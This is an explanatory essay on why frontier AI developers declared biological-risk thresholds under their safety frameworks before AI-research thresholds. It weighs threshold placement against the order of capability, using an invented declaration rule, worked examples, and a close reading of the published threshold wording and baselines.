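# Why AI developers declared biological risk levels before AI research levels: threshold placement or order of capability

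## What developers declared in 2025, and what they did not

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish safety frameworks, which are policies that set out the safeguards a company must have in place at each level of dangerous capability. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, calls its own the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI first published it in December 2023, and later said that its models at the time were still well short of the levels in the framework.

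The frameworks cover several fields. In biology, the main worry is misuse, because a model might help someone make a biological weapon who could not otherwise do so. In AI research, the worry is speed, because a model that can do AI researchers' work could help build its successors faster than people can check them. During 2025, both companies began to treat new models as having reached a dangerous level in biology, but reported that the same models had not reached the level for AI research. Neither company announced that it had reached an AI research threshold until November 2026.

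### Thresholds, uplift and declarations

A capability threshold is the written description of what a model must be able to do before a framework calls for stronger safeguards. Thresholds for weapons usually rest on uplift, which is how much more a person can do with a model than without it. A model can answer many virology questions and still provide little uplift if the person asking could have found the same facts in a library. Anthropic applied this idea to its safeguards against weapons, which target long, connected help that is "additive to what is already possible without large language models" rather than single facts that anyone can look up.

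Anthropic's CBRN-3 threshold covers models that could significantly help people with a basic science background obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A model that reaches this threshold needs AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which include stronger barriers against misuse and enough security to stop sophisticated criminals or terrorist groups from stealing the model. OpenAI has used two levels in each field since April 2025. High means that a model increases existing risks of severe harm, and Critical means that it creates new kinds of risk. In biology, a model is High if it "could meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm". The category also covers chemical weapons, but OpenAI prioritizes the biological tests because the possible harm is greater.

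In 2025 Anthropic's AI research threshold was AI R&D-4, which described a model able to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. OpenAI's corresponding category is AI self-improvement, which has its own High and Critical levels.

A declaration is a developer's public statement that a model has reached a threshold, or that the developer will treat the model as if it had. It is precautionary when the developer can neither show nor rule out that the model has reached the threshold. Most declarations appear in a system card, the document in which a developer reports its tests of a new model, and they apply to particular models, not whole product lines. GPT-5, for instance, included several models, and OpenAI named gpt-5-thinking, the one that reasons at length before it answers, in its declaration.

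### The declarations from May 2025 to November 2026

Anthropic went first, releasing Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections in May 2025. It had released every earlier model under the weaker ASL-2. OpenAI followed on 17 July with ChatGPT agent, a model that browses the web and runs code on a user's behalf. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) announced that OpenAI would treat the launch as High in biology, a first for any of its releases. Three weeks later, the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) did the same for gpt-5-thinking.

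The pattern held for more than a year. In July 2026 OpenAI treated three new models as High in biology and reported in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) that none of them reached High in self-improvement. That September it announced its first Critical rating, for cybersecurity, in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The pattern ended on 17 November 2026 with the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). Mowshowitz's newsletter review of that card, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), quotes the card's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra meets the High threshold for self-improvement but GPT-6.2 Sol does not.

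| Date | Developer and model | Declaration | On AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic: Claude Opus 4 | ASL-3 protections against CBRN weapons, as a precaution | No statement in the announcement |
| 17 July 2025 | OpenAI: ChatGPT agent | High in biology, as a precaution | No improvement on relevant tasks |
| 7 August 2025 | OpenAI: gpt-5-thinking | High in biology, as a precaution | "Modest improvement", but below High |
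| 9 July 2026 | OpenAI: GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | High in biology and cybersecurity | All three below High |
| 3 September 2026 | OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra | Critical in cybersecurity | Below High (inferred) |
| 17 November 2026 | OpenAI: GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | High in biology, Critical in cybersecurity | Astra at High, Sol below it |

Anthropic's announcement about Opus 4 dealt only with weapons and the security of the model. The company assessed the model separately against AI R&D-4 and did not find that it had reached that threshold. OpenAI compared ChatGPT agent with its predecessors, not with the threshold, so a reader has to infer from the missing High rating that the model fell short. The September 2026 entry is also an inference. OpenAI described GPT-6.2 Astra as the first model it had released at High in self-improvement, which implies that GPT-6 Astra, on sale since September, was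 below that level.

Google DeepMind reported a weaker signal in 2025, when one of its Gemini models set off an early warning for biological and related weapons. The warning calls for closer examination but is not a finding that the model has reached the threshold.

Anthropic announced earlier in November 2026 that it had met its own AI research threshold, whose wording it had changed since 2025. By December 2026 both companies had made declarations in both fields. The AI research declaration came exactly sixteen months after the biological one at OpenAI, and about a year and a half after it at Anthropic. Mowshowitz, often a severe critic of OpenAI, gave the company credit "for admitting this rather than dodging".

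### The first declarations were precautions

None of the 2025 declarations stated that a model had crossed the risk threshold. Anthropic wrote that it had not yet determined whether Opus 4 needed ASL-3 protections. Its policy requires them when a model reaches the threshold or when the company has not yet established that the model is sufficiently far below it. The policy also lets Anthropic apply a higher standard when it is not sure a model needs it, and the company relied on that provision for Opus 4.

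When Anthropic launched its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, it concluded that ASL-3 was unnecessary but warned that models in the near future might need it. It said it applied ASL-3 protections to Opus 4 early largely because it wanted to develop and test them before it had to depend on them. It ruled out any need for the level above ASL-3, and it reserved the right to loosen the protections if further testing showed that the model was below the threshold.

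OpenAI reasoned similarly. It had no "definitive evidence" that ChatGPT agent could give a novice the kind of help its threshold describes. But it considered its earlier models already "on the cusp" of High, and the new one was slightly better. OpenAI argued that a series of small improvements can push a model past a threshold even though each looks minor. Its safety advisory group recommended treating the launch as High, and the company put the matching safeguards in place. It repeated the wording about missing evidence almost exactly for GPT-5.

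The date of a precautionary declaration is hard to use as evidence of capability. It records when a company stopped being confident that its models fell below a threshold. The models may not reach the threshold until much later, and firm proof that they have may never come. If a company declares a level in one field as soon as it has doubts, but waits in another until it finds that a model meets the threshold, the first field will seem to lead even if the two abilities developed together.

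OpenAI's documents provide limited evidence of this. In 2025 the company treated biology as High as a precaution, but reported that GPT-5 had not met its High thresholds for self-improvement. The difference could simply be because a company doesn't need to take precautions when a model is far below a threshold. OpenAI's wording on biology also became more definite by November 2026. In July it was still "treating" the GPT-5.6 models as High. In the passage that Mowshowitz quotes from the November card, it "determined" that both GPT-6.2 models meet the High threshold in biology, and it used the same verb for Astra in self-improvement.

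The choice of verb may be only house style. OpenAI also wrote that it was treating GPT-5.6 Sol as High in cybersecurity, and later described the same model as having been "assessed at" High, as if the two phrases meant the same thing. Still, the sixteen-month gap is measured from a precaution in one field to a finding in another, and the gap between findings in the two fields is probably shorter.

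### Two explanations of the order

Taken at face value, the table suggests that the ability to enable misuse comes before the ability to do useful research. On the capability-order explanation, developers declared biological risk levels first because models became dangerous in biology before they could do AI research. This is plausible at first glance. A novice who wants to make a weapon lacks knowledge, which language models supplied well from the start. Research requires long stretches of independent work, in which an early mistake can spoil everything after it, and models became capable of that later.

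According to the threshold-placement explanation, developers declared biology first because its threshold was easier to reach. A model meets the biology threshold if it can help a beginner, but it must be able to replace an employee to meet the AI research threshold. A model might be equally good at both subjects and still meet only the first. Similarly, a school that gives a swimming badge for one length of the pool and a running badge for a marathon will hand out swimming badges first, even if its pupils swim no better than they run.

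Both explanations fit the dates in the table, and both can be partly true. They predict different results for thresholds of similar difficulty. An AI research threshold comparable to the biological one would require only that a model could meaningfully help a novice do machine-learning work. If placement explains the order, models should have passed such a threshold at about the same time as the biological one, or sooner; if capability explains it, they should still have passed the biological one first. The same comparison could be made by raising the biological threshold to require that a model do the whole job of a working biologist.

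It is hard to decide which thresholds in biology and AI research count as similar, because the two fields share no unit of measurement. One could match thresholds by the skill of the person the model helps, by the share of a professional's job the model can do, or by the harm that might follow, and these methods could give different answers.

The matching order of declarations at Anthropic and OpenAI also does little to settle the question. Both companies had set their biological threshold at helping a beginner and their AI research threshold at doing much or all of a researcher's work. If threshold placement produced the order at one company, it would have produced it at the other, so the second case is hardly independent of the first.

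Which explanation is right affects what people should prepare for. If dangerous biological help really does come first, governments and companies can respond to a biological declaration by concentrating on who uses the models and for what, and can expect some time before AI begins to speed up its own development. If the order comes from where the companies put their thresholds, they can't count on that time. Models could already be contributing a good deal to AI research when the first biological declaration appears, and companies would have nothing to declare in the AI research category because a large contribution can still fall short of a whole job.

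The timing of the two risks makes this worse. A biological threat from an ordinary user starts when the public gets access to a model, so a declaration on launch day can still be in time, but a model can speed up AI research inside the company months before anyone outside has heard of it. METR, a research nonprofit that tests models for catastrophic risks, found no such danger when it evaluated GPT-5 before release. But according to OpenAI, METR pointed out that if it had found one, the best time to act would already have passed when it received access. In November 2026, OpenAI called GPT-6.2 Astra the first model at High in self-improvement that it had deployed externally, which does not rule out that an unreleased model reached that level sooner.

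## What decides the order in which thresholds are declared

When a company declares a threshold depends on how good its models are, where it put the threshold, how far it trusts its own tests, and how much doubt it accepts before it acts. A simple rule combines these factors and shows how far each can move the date.

### A rule for the date of a declaration

Suppose a developer scores its models in each field on some scale. It declares field *d* at the first time *t* when

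c(t) + k·s ≥ θ

Here c(t) is the developer's estimate of capability at time t, s is the uncertainty in that estimate, and θ is the threshold. Each field has its own values. The weight k stands for caution. With k at 1, the developer declares as soon as the true capability could plausibly have reached the threshold. With k at 0, it waits until its best estimate reaches the threshold. A negative k describes a developer that wants firm proof before declaring.

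In this invented example, capability in both biology and AI research starts at 30 points and rises by 2 points a month, so c(t) = 30 + 2t, with an uncertainty of 6 points in both. The developer sets its biology threshold at 40 with k = 1 and its AI research threshold at 70 with k = 0. It declares biology at month 2, when 30 + 2t + 6 reaches 40, and AI research at month 20, when 30 + 2t reaches 70. The declarations come 18 months apart even though the models were equally good at both subjects throughout.

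Placement accounts for 15 of those 18 months, because the thresholds are 30 points apart and the models gain 2 points a month. The standard of proof accounts for the other 3, because developers declare the biology threshold 6 points early out of caution but don't do the same for AI research.

Suppose AI research has a head start of 10 points, so that its capability is 40 + 2t. The developer then declares the AI research threshold at month 15, still 13 months after the biology threshold, even though its models were better at AI research from the first day. The two declarations would fall in the same month only if the head start were 36 points.

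| Invented case | Biology declared | AI research declared | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds 40 and 70, caution only in biology | Month 2 | Month 20 | 18 months |
| Same, but equal caution in both fields | Month 2 | Month 17 | 15 months |
| Both thresholds at 40, caution only in biology | Month 2 | Month 5 | 3 months |
| Thresholds 40 and 70, AI research 10 points ahead | Month 2 | Month 15 | 13 months |
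| Thresholds 40 and 70, AI research 36 points ahead | Month 2 | Month 2 | None |

The order of declarations therefore does not by itself establish the order of capability. If both fields progress at the same rate, the time between the declarations equals the difference in thresholds, plus the difference in caution, minus any head start in AI research, all divided by that rate. The two dates supply only the time between the declarations, which is not enough to work out the other quantities.

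Different mixes of placement and caution can also produce the same dates. If the biology threshold in the first case were 50 and the uncertainty 16, the developer would still declare the biology level at month 2. Placement would then account for only 10 of the 18 months and caution for 8.

This may be closer to what happened, because helping a novice is harder than it sounds. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses a randomized trial by the research group Active Site in which novices attempted a multi-step virology task. Of those with language models, 5.2% completed it, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet, and the difference was not significant. The post argues that experts benefit from models well before novices do. *AI and biological risk* gives the same order, with help for experts already available and help for novices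 forecast for late 2025. If that is right, companies could have chosen a lower threshold in biology than one about novices, and caution may explain more of the early declarations than the word "novice" suggests.

The rule leaves out release schedules and the limits of testing. Companies usually declare a threshold when they launch a model, so the actual date slips to the next release. Also, c(t) is only an estimate, which improves with testing. Anthropic says it made biological weapons a major initial focus of its tests because of the possible consequences, and a company that tests one field more thoroughly may notice progress there sooner.

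### Where thresholds and standards of proof come from

Companies choose thresholds mainly by the harm they fear and don't try to make them equally difficult to reach. The fullest public account of how one might choose thresholds by harm is Holden Karnofsky's *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024). Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic to work on its framework, looked for abilities that could plausibly lead to a nontrivial chance of more than $100 billion in damage or a substantial chance of more than $10 billion. He also limited his search to abilities that might emerge fairly soon and whose risks would be hard to contain.

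In biology, the ability to advise a nonexpert passed this filter. For AI research, Karnofsky set the threshold at the ability to do all the work of the main research teams at a top AI company at similar cost, or to speed up AI progress dramatically compared with 2022–2024. The two thresholds require very different levels of skill, which makes sense if thresholds are based on harm, because one person with good advice might cause a catastrophe with a pathogen, while a model that helps a student train a small neural network endangers nobody.

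A low biological threshold is also common across the industry. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, found that published frameworks typically contain slight variations on one threshold: whether a model significantly enables people with limited scientific expertise.

It is harder to check whether the thresholds in the two fields represent equal harm. Karnofsky noted that companies had published their thresholds with little explanation of how they arrived at them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI 16% for setting a risk tolerance. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but the review found no explicit link between that definition and the company's capability thresholds. Researchers have no agreed alternative.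 The *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, says it is still unclear which thresholds would be appropriate and how to set them.

Standards of proof are easier to compare, at least as written in policies. Anthropic's May 2025 policy applied its "sufficiently far below" test to both AI research and weapons, so the rule's k was above zero in both fields. The example's k of 0 for AI research would describe Anthropic only if its practice differed from its policy.

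MIRI, a nonprofit that studies extreme risks from AI, argues in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* that developers are too confident. In the rule, this means s is too small. If caution differed between the fields, correcting s would move the two dates by different amounts. In the first case, raising s from 6 to 10 brings the biology declaration forward to month 0 but leaves the AI research declaration at month 20, because the developer gives uncertainty no weight in that field.

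Uncertainty can also grow as a model approaches a threshold. Karnofsky pointed out in 2024 that most tests were much easier than the dangerous task. Failing an easy test clearly shows that a model is far from the threshold, but passing one doesn't show how close it is. He proposed preparing "limit evals", the hardest tests that anyone could run in principle, such as having a model guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making a weapon. Passing one would still leave some doubt about what the model could do in the real world, but he argued that developers should then assume a strong possibility that it has the dangerous ability.

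In the first case, a developer with k = 1 declares biology at month 2, and one that demands firm proof, with k = −1, declares it at month 8. The real interval has been longer than these six months. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a 2026 post about Anthropic's revised framework, Karnofsky wrote that more than nine months after Opus 4 the company still had no compelling evidence that the biological risk was high, even after a well-resourced randomized trial. He called this interval a "grey zone" and concluded that he had been wrong to imagine a single risk line. A company has to choose a declaration date within that zone, and choosing differently in each field can put the declarations months apart.

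The level of a threshold may affect the standard of proof. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, discusses two later Anthropic thresholds, CB-1 for known chemical and biological weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. Anthropic concluded that its Mythos 5 model met CB-1 but not CB-2, yet added protections against both. The post argues that a company needs evidence about nearly every step towards a weapon to show that a model has crossed CB-2, but can conclude that it has not by pointing to one missing step. A company can always find such a step because nobody can ethically test the whole process.

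The argument partly carries over to AI research. If a threshold requires a model to do a researcher's entire job, one weak skill is enough to keep the model below it. But a company can legally test a model on the whole job, and it can't do the same with building a weapon, so uncertainty about AI research should be easier to reduce. A smaller allowance for uncertainty about AI research could therefore be reasonable. It could also reflect the burden of declaring a threshold reached, since Karnofsky described strong pressure inside Anthropic to find that models lacked the abilities in its highest thresholds.

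### The missing common scale

The worked example can compare the biology threshold of 40 with the AI research threshold of 70 because it scores both fields on the same scale. Real tests of biology and AI research don't share a scale. Suppose the developer doubles every number on its biology scale, so that capability becomes 60 + 4t, uncertainty 12 and the threshold 80. The models are the same and the developer still declares the biology threshold at month 2, but that threshold now looks higher than the AI research threshold of 70. Calling one threshold "low" and the other "high" therefore requires a common scale, and the 15 months credited to placement depend on that scale too.

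Psychologists who design tests have long dealt with a related problem. Their item response theory puts a person's ability and a question's difficulty on one axis. In a simplified form of the model in *Position* (2025), a paper on the foundations of AI testing, the chance of a correct answer is σ(a·m − b), where m is ability, b is difficulty, a is how sharply the question separates strong from weak test-takers, and σ converts any number into a probability. When a is 1, adding 10 points to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, so the data determine the distance between ability and difficulty but not where zero lies. *Position* also warns that some evaluations use "capability" to mean this hidden ability and others use it to mean average accuracy, which invites misreading.

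*Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) points out that the choice of scale for such a hidden factor is generally arbitrary. It avoids the problem by measuring difficulty in bits, a unit with a true zero, but only for abstract sequence puzzles. Nobody has a comparable measure of how difficult it is to give virology advice or design a training run.

One could put the two fields on a common difficulty scale by giving the same test-takers questions from both. The result would depend on who takes the test, because difficulty in this tradition is based on people's or systems' actual responses, as *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) explains. If AI models take the test, biology questions count as easy whenever models are good at biology, so "the threshold is low" and "models got there first" become the same explanation. If humans take it, the two explanations stay separate,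 but the scale reflects what humans find hard.

That paper instead rates difficulty by what the task demands. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) also aims for scales that hold across subjects, and notes that how to calibrate several separate dimensions of ability remains an important question. Such ratings might eventually place both thresholds on one scale, but for now any comparison has to use a rougher measure.

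### The human, the hour and the matched pair

The most natural yardstick is the human whose work the model matches. Karnofsky used it to keep speculation in check, by asking what would follow if a model had the mental abilities of a particular type of expert and anyone could copy it. This yardstick is difficult to apply to the companies' thresholds because they refer to people in different roles. Biological thresholds refer to a novice whom the model helps, while AI research thresholds refer to a researcher whom it replaces.

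Karnofsky's version of the biological threshold requires a model to advise a college-educated nonexpert as effectively as a human expert would. This is a higher standard than Anthropic's AI research threshold in that the model has to match an expert rather than an entry-level researcher, but a lower one in that the model only gives advice and someone else does the work. The companies' own biological thresholds are looser still, since help can be significant without being as good as an expert's. Comparing thresholds therefore requires looking at both whose work a model matches and how much of that work it does.

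Measuring tasks by length avoids the question of how to rank capabilities in different fields, because an hour is the same unit in all of them. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it can complete half the time. This measure suits AI research well. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* describes a checkpoint in Anthropic's October 2024 policy that was defined in hours, for software tasks that would take an expert between two and eight hours. The checkpoint was well below the threshold for automating AI research.

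Biological help is harder to measure by task length. A novice's project might last months, while an adviser can answer each question in a few minutes, so the same threshold could correspond to a very long task or a very short one. Much laboratory time is also spent waiting for things to grow. Task length works best as a measure when the model does the whole job itself, so it is a good way to compare a working biologist with a working AI researcher but a poor way to compare help given to beginners.

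The remaining option is to compare biology and AI research thresholds of the same kind without scoring them. Thresholds for helping a beginner would be paired with each other, as would thresholds for doing a whole job. The order within each pair would come from the dates, so no one would have to decide how many points separate a novice from an expert.

Karnofsky's list contains a rough pair of tripwires at the level of top experts. His advanced biological tripwire is a model that could raise several moderately resourced state weapons programs to the level of a well-resourced team of top experts, and his AI research tripwire also refers to top teams. Anthropic added a biological threshold about moderately resourced state programs in March 2025. But there is no official threshold for helping a beginner do machine learning, because that help would not cause a catastrophe. Any date for when models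 could give it has to come from tests and trials designed for other purposes. Pairing biological and AI research thresholds also requires judging which tasks are comparable, since a novice who follows laboratory instructions needs manual skill, while a novice who trains a model mostly needs a computer.

Even so, pairing is the best of these measures for this question because it makes the fewest assumptions about scale. Hours of work can supplement pairing where a model does the whole job.

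### What people have argued in print

Only parts of the placement argument have been published. After Anthropic released Opus 4, an outside reader of its policy wrote online that they were disappointed the AI research threshold was so high. The reader wished Anthropic had used its old software checkpoint, which models seemed to have roughly reached, and thought ASL-3 protections would suit both that checkpoint and the biological threshold. The reader came close to saying that with a lower AI research threshold, Anthropic would have declared both thresholds at about the same time.

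General improvements in AI models raise their ability in both biology and AI research. If giving a beginner significant help takes less ability than doing a professional's whole job, a steadily improving model will usually reach the biological threshold first, even if it is no better at biology than at AI research.

The argument shows that threshold placement would be enough to produce the order, but not that placement actually caused it. Its weakest step is the claim that giving a beginner significant help takes less ability, and the trial with novices gives some reason to doubt that claim.

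Support for the capability-order explanation is even more indirect. Anthropic reported in its account of its ASL-3 protections that Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor on some weapons-related tasks, and it has attributed its precaution to such improvements. That claim concerns progress within biology and does not compare biology with AI research. A model can improve enough to cross a low threshold in one subject without being any better at that subject than at others.

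Forecasters expected the biological threshold to come first. Traders in a play-money prediction market, *The first Anthropic-trained AI system to qualify as ASL-3*, put the chance that misuse rather than autonomy would be the reason at 90%. By May 2025, the market's terms for a misuse outcome required Anthropic to announce reaching the CBRN threshold before either the AI research threshold or the software checkpoint. The forecast is somewhat more interesting because it included the easier checkpoint, but traders were still betting on what Anthropic would announce, and they could read the thresholds.

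### What each explanation predicts

The two explanations disagree about what would happen under other thresholds, and some of those cases have evidence.

| Comparison | If placement explains the order | If capability explains the order |
|---|---|---|
| Significant help for a beginner in each field | Models provide it in AI research at about the same time as in biology, or earlier | Models provide it in biology first |
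| A professional's whole job in each field | Models can do the AI researcher's job at about the same time, or earlier | Models can do the biologist's job first |
| The AI research threshold and a biological threshold for expert programs | Biology's lead shrinks or disappears | Models still reach the biological threshold first |
| State of AI research at the first biological declaration | Models already do much useful work, though less than a whole job | Models contribute little |
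| A company rewrites one of its thresholds | The order can change while the models stay the same | Dates move, but the order survives all but large changes |

The two comparisons of matched tasks are the most informative, provided that the same standard of proof applies to both fields. Evidence that models were already useful in AI research in 2025 would be weaker support for the threshold placement explanation, because models might have been even more useful in biology.

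The comparisons could also give a split result. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that biology starts at 40 points and gains 1 a month, while AI research starts at 30 and gains 2. If both thresholds are set at 45, the level of simple help, models reach the biology threshold after 5 months and the AI research threshold after 7.5. If both are set at 60, the level of expert work, models reach the AI research threshold after 15 months and the biology threshold after 20. Which capability arrived first would then depend on the level being compared.

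## What each threshold asks of a model

The published thresholds are more complicated than the shorthand "helping a novice" and "replacing a researcher". METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with published safety frameworks, three of which matter most here. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from 15 April and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) from 14 May. Google DeepMind published its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) in February and replaced it with a new version in September. It revised the framework again in April 2026, according to the newsletter post *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

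The table breaks the thresholds into their parts and uses Google's September wording.

| Threshold | Whom the model helps or replaces | What it has to achieve | Compared with | Must it work alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High in biology | Helps people with a basic relevant technical background | Meaningful help that enables them to create a known threat | Tools available in 2021 | No |
| OpenAI, High in self-improvement | Helps every OpenAI researcher | The effect of a very good mid-career engineer assisting each of them | The same researchers in 2024 | Not necessarily |
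| OpenAI, Critical in biology | Helps an expert, or replaces everyone involved | A highly dangerous new threat, or the full production of a regulated or new one | Not stated | Only for full production |
| OpenAI, Critical in self-improvement | Replaces AI researchers | Superhuman research, or a new model generation in a fifth of the time | Progress in 2024 | Yes |
| Anthropic, CBRN-3 | Helps people with a basic science or technical background | Significant help towards a weapon | Online resources of 2023 | No |
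| Anthropic, CBRN-4 | Helps moderately resourced state programs | Brings a team of junior biologists close to world class | The team's own skills | No |
| Anthropic, AI R&D-4 | Replaces an entry-level, remote-only researcher | All of the work | Not stated | Yes |
| Anthropic, AI R&D-5 | Not stated | Two years of average progress in one | Progress from 2018 to 2024 | Not necessarily |
| Google, weapons uplift | Helps actors with low to medium resources | Additional expected harm on a severe scale | A world without generative AI | No |
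| Google, AI research acceleration | Helps AI developers | Substantially faster AI progress | Historical rates | Not necessarily |
| Google, AI research automation | Replaces any Google team that works on improving AI | All of the work, at about the same cost | Not stated | Yes |

### The people in the thresholds

The biological thresholds describe people with some technical background. OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with a "basic relevant technical background". Anthropic gives an undergraduate degree in science or engineering as an example, and assumes that the person starts with money, up to a year to spend and no specialized expertise.

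Allowing a year makes Anthropic's threshold easier to reach in one way, because the person can keep going back to the model with new problems. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), a report on the safeguards for Opus 4, draws on talks with biosecurity experts to argue that most of the danger comes from repeated help over long periods. But the person without the model also has a year to search the internet, so the model has to provide help that the search would not.

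Google describes people by their resources rather than their education. The February framework referred to a "low-resourced actor", and the September one also covers those with medium resources. A trained biologist with little money would fit either description. If experts benefit from models before novices do, as the forum post on the virology trial argued, Google's threshold could be easier to reach than the other two.

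The AI research thresholds compare a model with the companies' own staff, who are already among the most skilled people in the field. Even the entry-level researcher in AI R&D-4 is someone Anthropic would hire. But Anthropic limits the job to remote work, so the model only needs to do what a person could do from a computer at home.

OpenAI's High threshold for self-improvement is closer to the biological ones, because the model has to help a person rather than replace one. A professional researcher is in some respects easier to help than a novice, because the researcher can ask precise questions and throw away bad answers, while a novice may follow a wrong instruction for weeks. A model that often makes mistakes could therefore help the researcher but not the novice. But the researcher already knows the textbook material, so the model has to contribute actual work, whereas a novice can benefit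 from basic explanations.

### How much the model has to do

OpenAI's biological threshold requires "meaningful" help, and Anthropic's requires the model to help "significantly", but neither framework gives a number. Anthropic says in a footnote that it is uncertain how to choose a specific threshold, and it keeps a confidential list of abilities that would lead it to strengthen its protections. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) found no clear mapping between OpenAI's levels and particular tests or scores. A company can therefore raise or lower its biological threshold without rewriting its framework, by changing which test results it counts as meaningful.

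OpenAI's full wording is stricter than its usual summary. The framework requires help that "enables" novices to create a known threat, so on a strict reading, a novice who gets much further with the model but still fails does not count. The *GPT-5* system card is looser because it omits the comparison with 2021 and the restriction to known threats. The virology trial with novices counted how many people completed the task, so it is a better test of the strict version.

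Anthropic's definitions of CBRN-3 are similarly inconsistent about "and" and "or". The summary in its policy refers to people who create or obtain weapons and deploy them. The detailed definition refers to "obtaining, producing, or deploying" them, so significant help with one stage could be enough. Anthropic used both versions in its report on the Opus 4 safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum describes an even looser industry consensus, in which a model crosses the threshold if it meaningfully reduces the expertise, resources or time that low-skill actors need. Saving such a person time might then count even if they could have succeeded without the model.

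The highest AI research thresholds are more exact. AI R&D-5 uses effective compute, which combines the computing power used to train a model with improvements in method. Anthropic estimated that between 2018 and early 2024, computing power grew 4.2-fold a year, while better algorithms multiplied effective compute by a further 2.8 a year and improvements made after training by 3, for total growth of about 35 times a year. A model reaches the threshold if it causes two years' worth of that growth in one year, which is 35², or roughly 1,200 times. Anthropic rounds this to 1,000. A projection of such growth is enough to meet the threshold.

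One way to reach OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement is to produce a new generation of models, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and to sustain that pace for several months. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example, which implies about twenty weeks without the speed-up. Anthropic's threshold requires only a doubling, as did the example in Google's February framework. But OpenAI's Critical level also covers a "superhuman research-scientist agent", which OpenAI calls a leading indicator, so a model could reach that level before progress measurably speeds up.

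A model can also reach OpenAI's Critical level in biology in two ways. It can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or it can use laboratory equipment to complete the production of a regulated or new biological threat without human intervention. The second requires full automation, as several of the AI research thresholds do.

Anthropic also defines CBRN-4 by how much a model helps people. The model must be able to raise a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists to nearly the level of a world-class state weapons team. This is arguably harder than reaching AI R&D-4, for which entry-level work is enough, even though both thresholds are numbered 4. The numbers also don't reliably match the security required. Anthropic called AI R&D-4 "ASL-4 autonomy" in the Opus 4 system card, but it requires ASL-3 security, the same as CBRN-3.

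### Why an older baseline lowers the threshold

A threshold based on uplift needs a baseline, meaning the situation without the model. OpenAI's baseline for biology is unlimited access to the tools of 2021, the year before ChatGPT appeared. Its baseline for self-improvement is the researchers' situation in 2024, when AI could already write a good deal of code. With the older baseline, a new model's measured uplift includes all the help that earlier models already provided.

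In the rule from the previous section, the threshold θ becomes b + u, where b is what a person can achieve with the baseline tools and u is the uplift the framework requires. Suppose a novice scores 10 points on a task with the tools of 2021 and 25 with those of 2024, and the framework requires an uplift of 30. The threshold is then 40 points with the older baseline and 55 with the newer one. If models raise the novice's score by 2 points a month, they reach the threshold seven and a half months earlier with the older baseline.

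Likewise, if OpenAI had compared its AI researchers with their situation in 2021, the help they were already getting in 2024 would have counted towards the threshold. The difference in baselines therefore tends to make the biological declaration come first, as it did.

How far it pushes them depends on how much models helped novices before 2025. If early chatbots gave novices little help in the laboratory, then b is nearly the same for 2021 and 2024, and the choice of year hardly matters in biology. The virology trial makes this quite plausible. The choice of year could matter more in AI research, because programmers started using AI tools early.

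OpenAI seems to have chosen 2021 to capture the total effect of modern AI. It tracks a risk only if the harm would be "net new", meaning that nobody could cause it without frontier AI, using existing tools such as those available in 2021. This condition also applies to self-improvement, but OpenAI doesn't explain why that threshold starts from 2024. The company may have chosen that year because it was worried about its research speeding up beyond its existing pace.

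Anthropic chose 2023 as the comparison year for CBRN-3 to see how much risk the current generation of models creates. Its phrase "2023-level online resources" doesn't make clear whether that year's chatbots are part of the baseline. AI R&D-4 has no baseline because it depends only on whether a model does the researcher's work, so an older comparison year could not have made it easier to reach.

Google also used different baselines for different fields. Its weapons threshold compares the model with a world without generative AI, so every advance in generative AI counts toward the threshold. In the February framework, the threshold for automating AI research required a model to do the work at a competitive cost compared with humans who use AI tools. That comparison gets harder for a model as the tools improve, because better tools lower the human researchers' cost per result.

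Fixed baselines are useful because they capture the combined effect of the small improvements that worried OpenAI when it released ChatGPT agent. But testers cannot give participants the internet as it was in 2021, and Anthropic concedes that its comparison with 2023 is hard to make in practice. In Anthropic's trial for Opus 4, the control group used basic internet resources available at the time. If the internet had become more useful since 2023, the trial understated uplift as the policy defines it, and Anthropic had to judge how much to add to the measured result.

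### Where the wording supports the placement explanation

AI R&D-4 fits the threshold-placement explanation best because it requires a model to fully automate the researcher's work, which is much more than the significant help that CBRN-3 requires. A model that did nine-tenths of that work faster than any human would still not meet the threshold.

OpenAI's High threshold for self-improvement lets strengths make up for weaknesses, because the model's overall impact has to be "equivalent to" giving every researcher an assistant. Suppose a human assistant spends half the week writing code and half working out why experiments failed. A model that is useless at the second task but writes code many times faster might still have the same impact as the assistant. If so, it would meet OpenAI's threshold but not Anthropic's.

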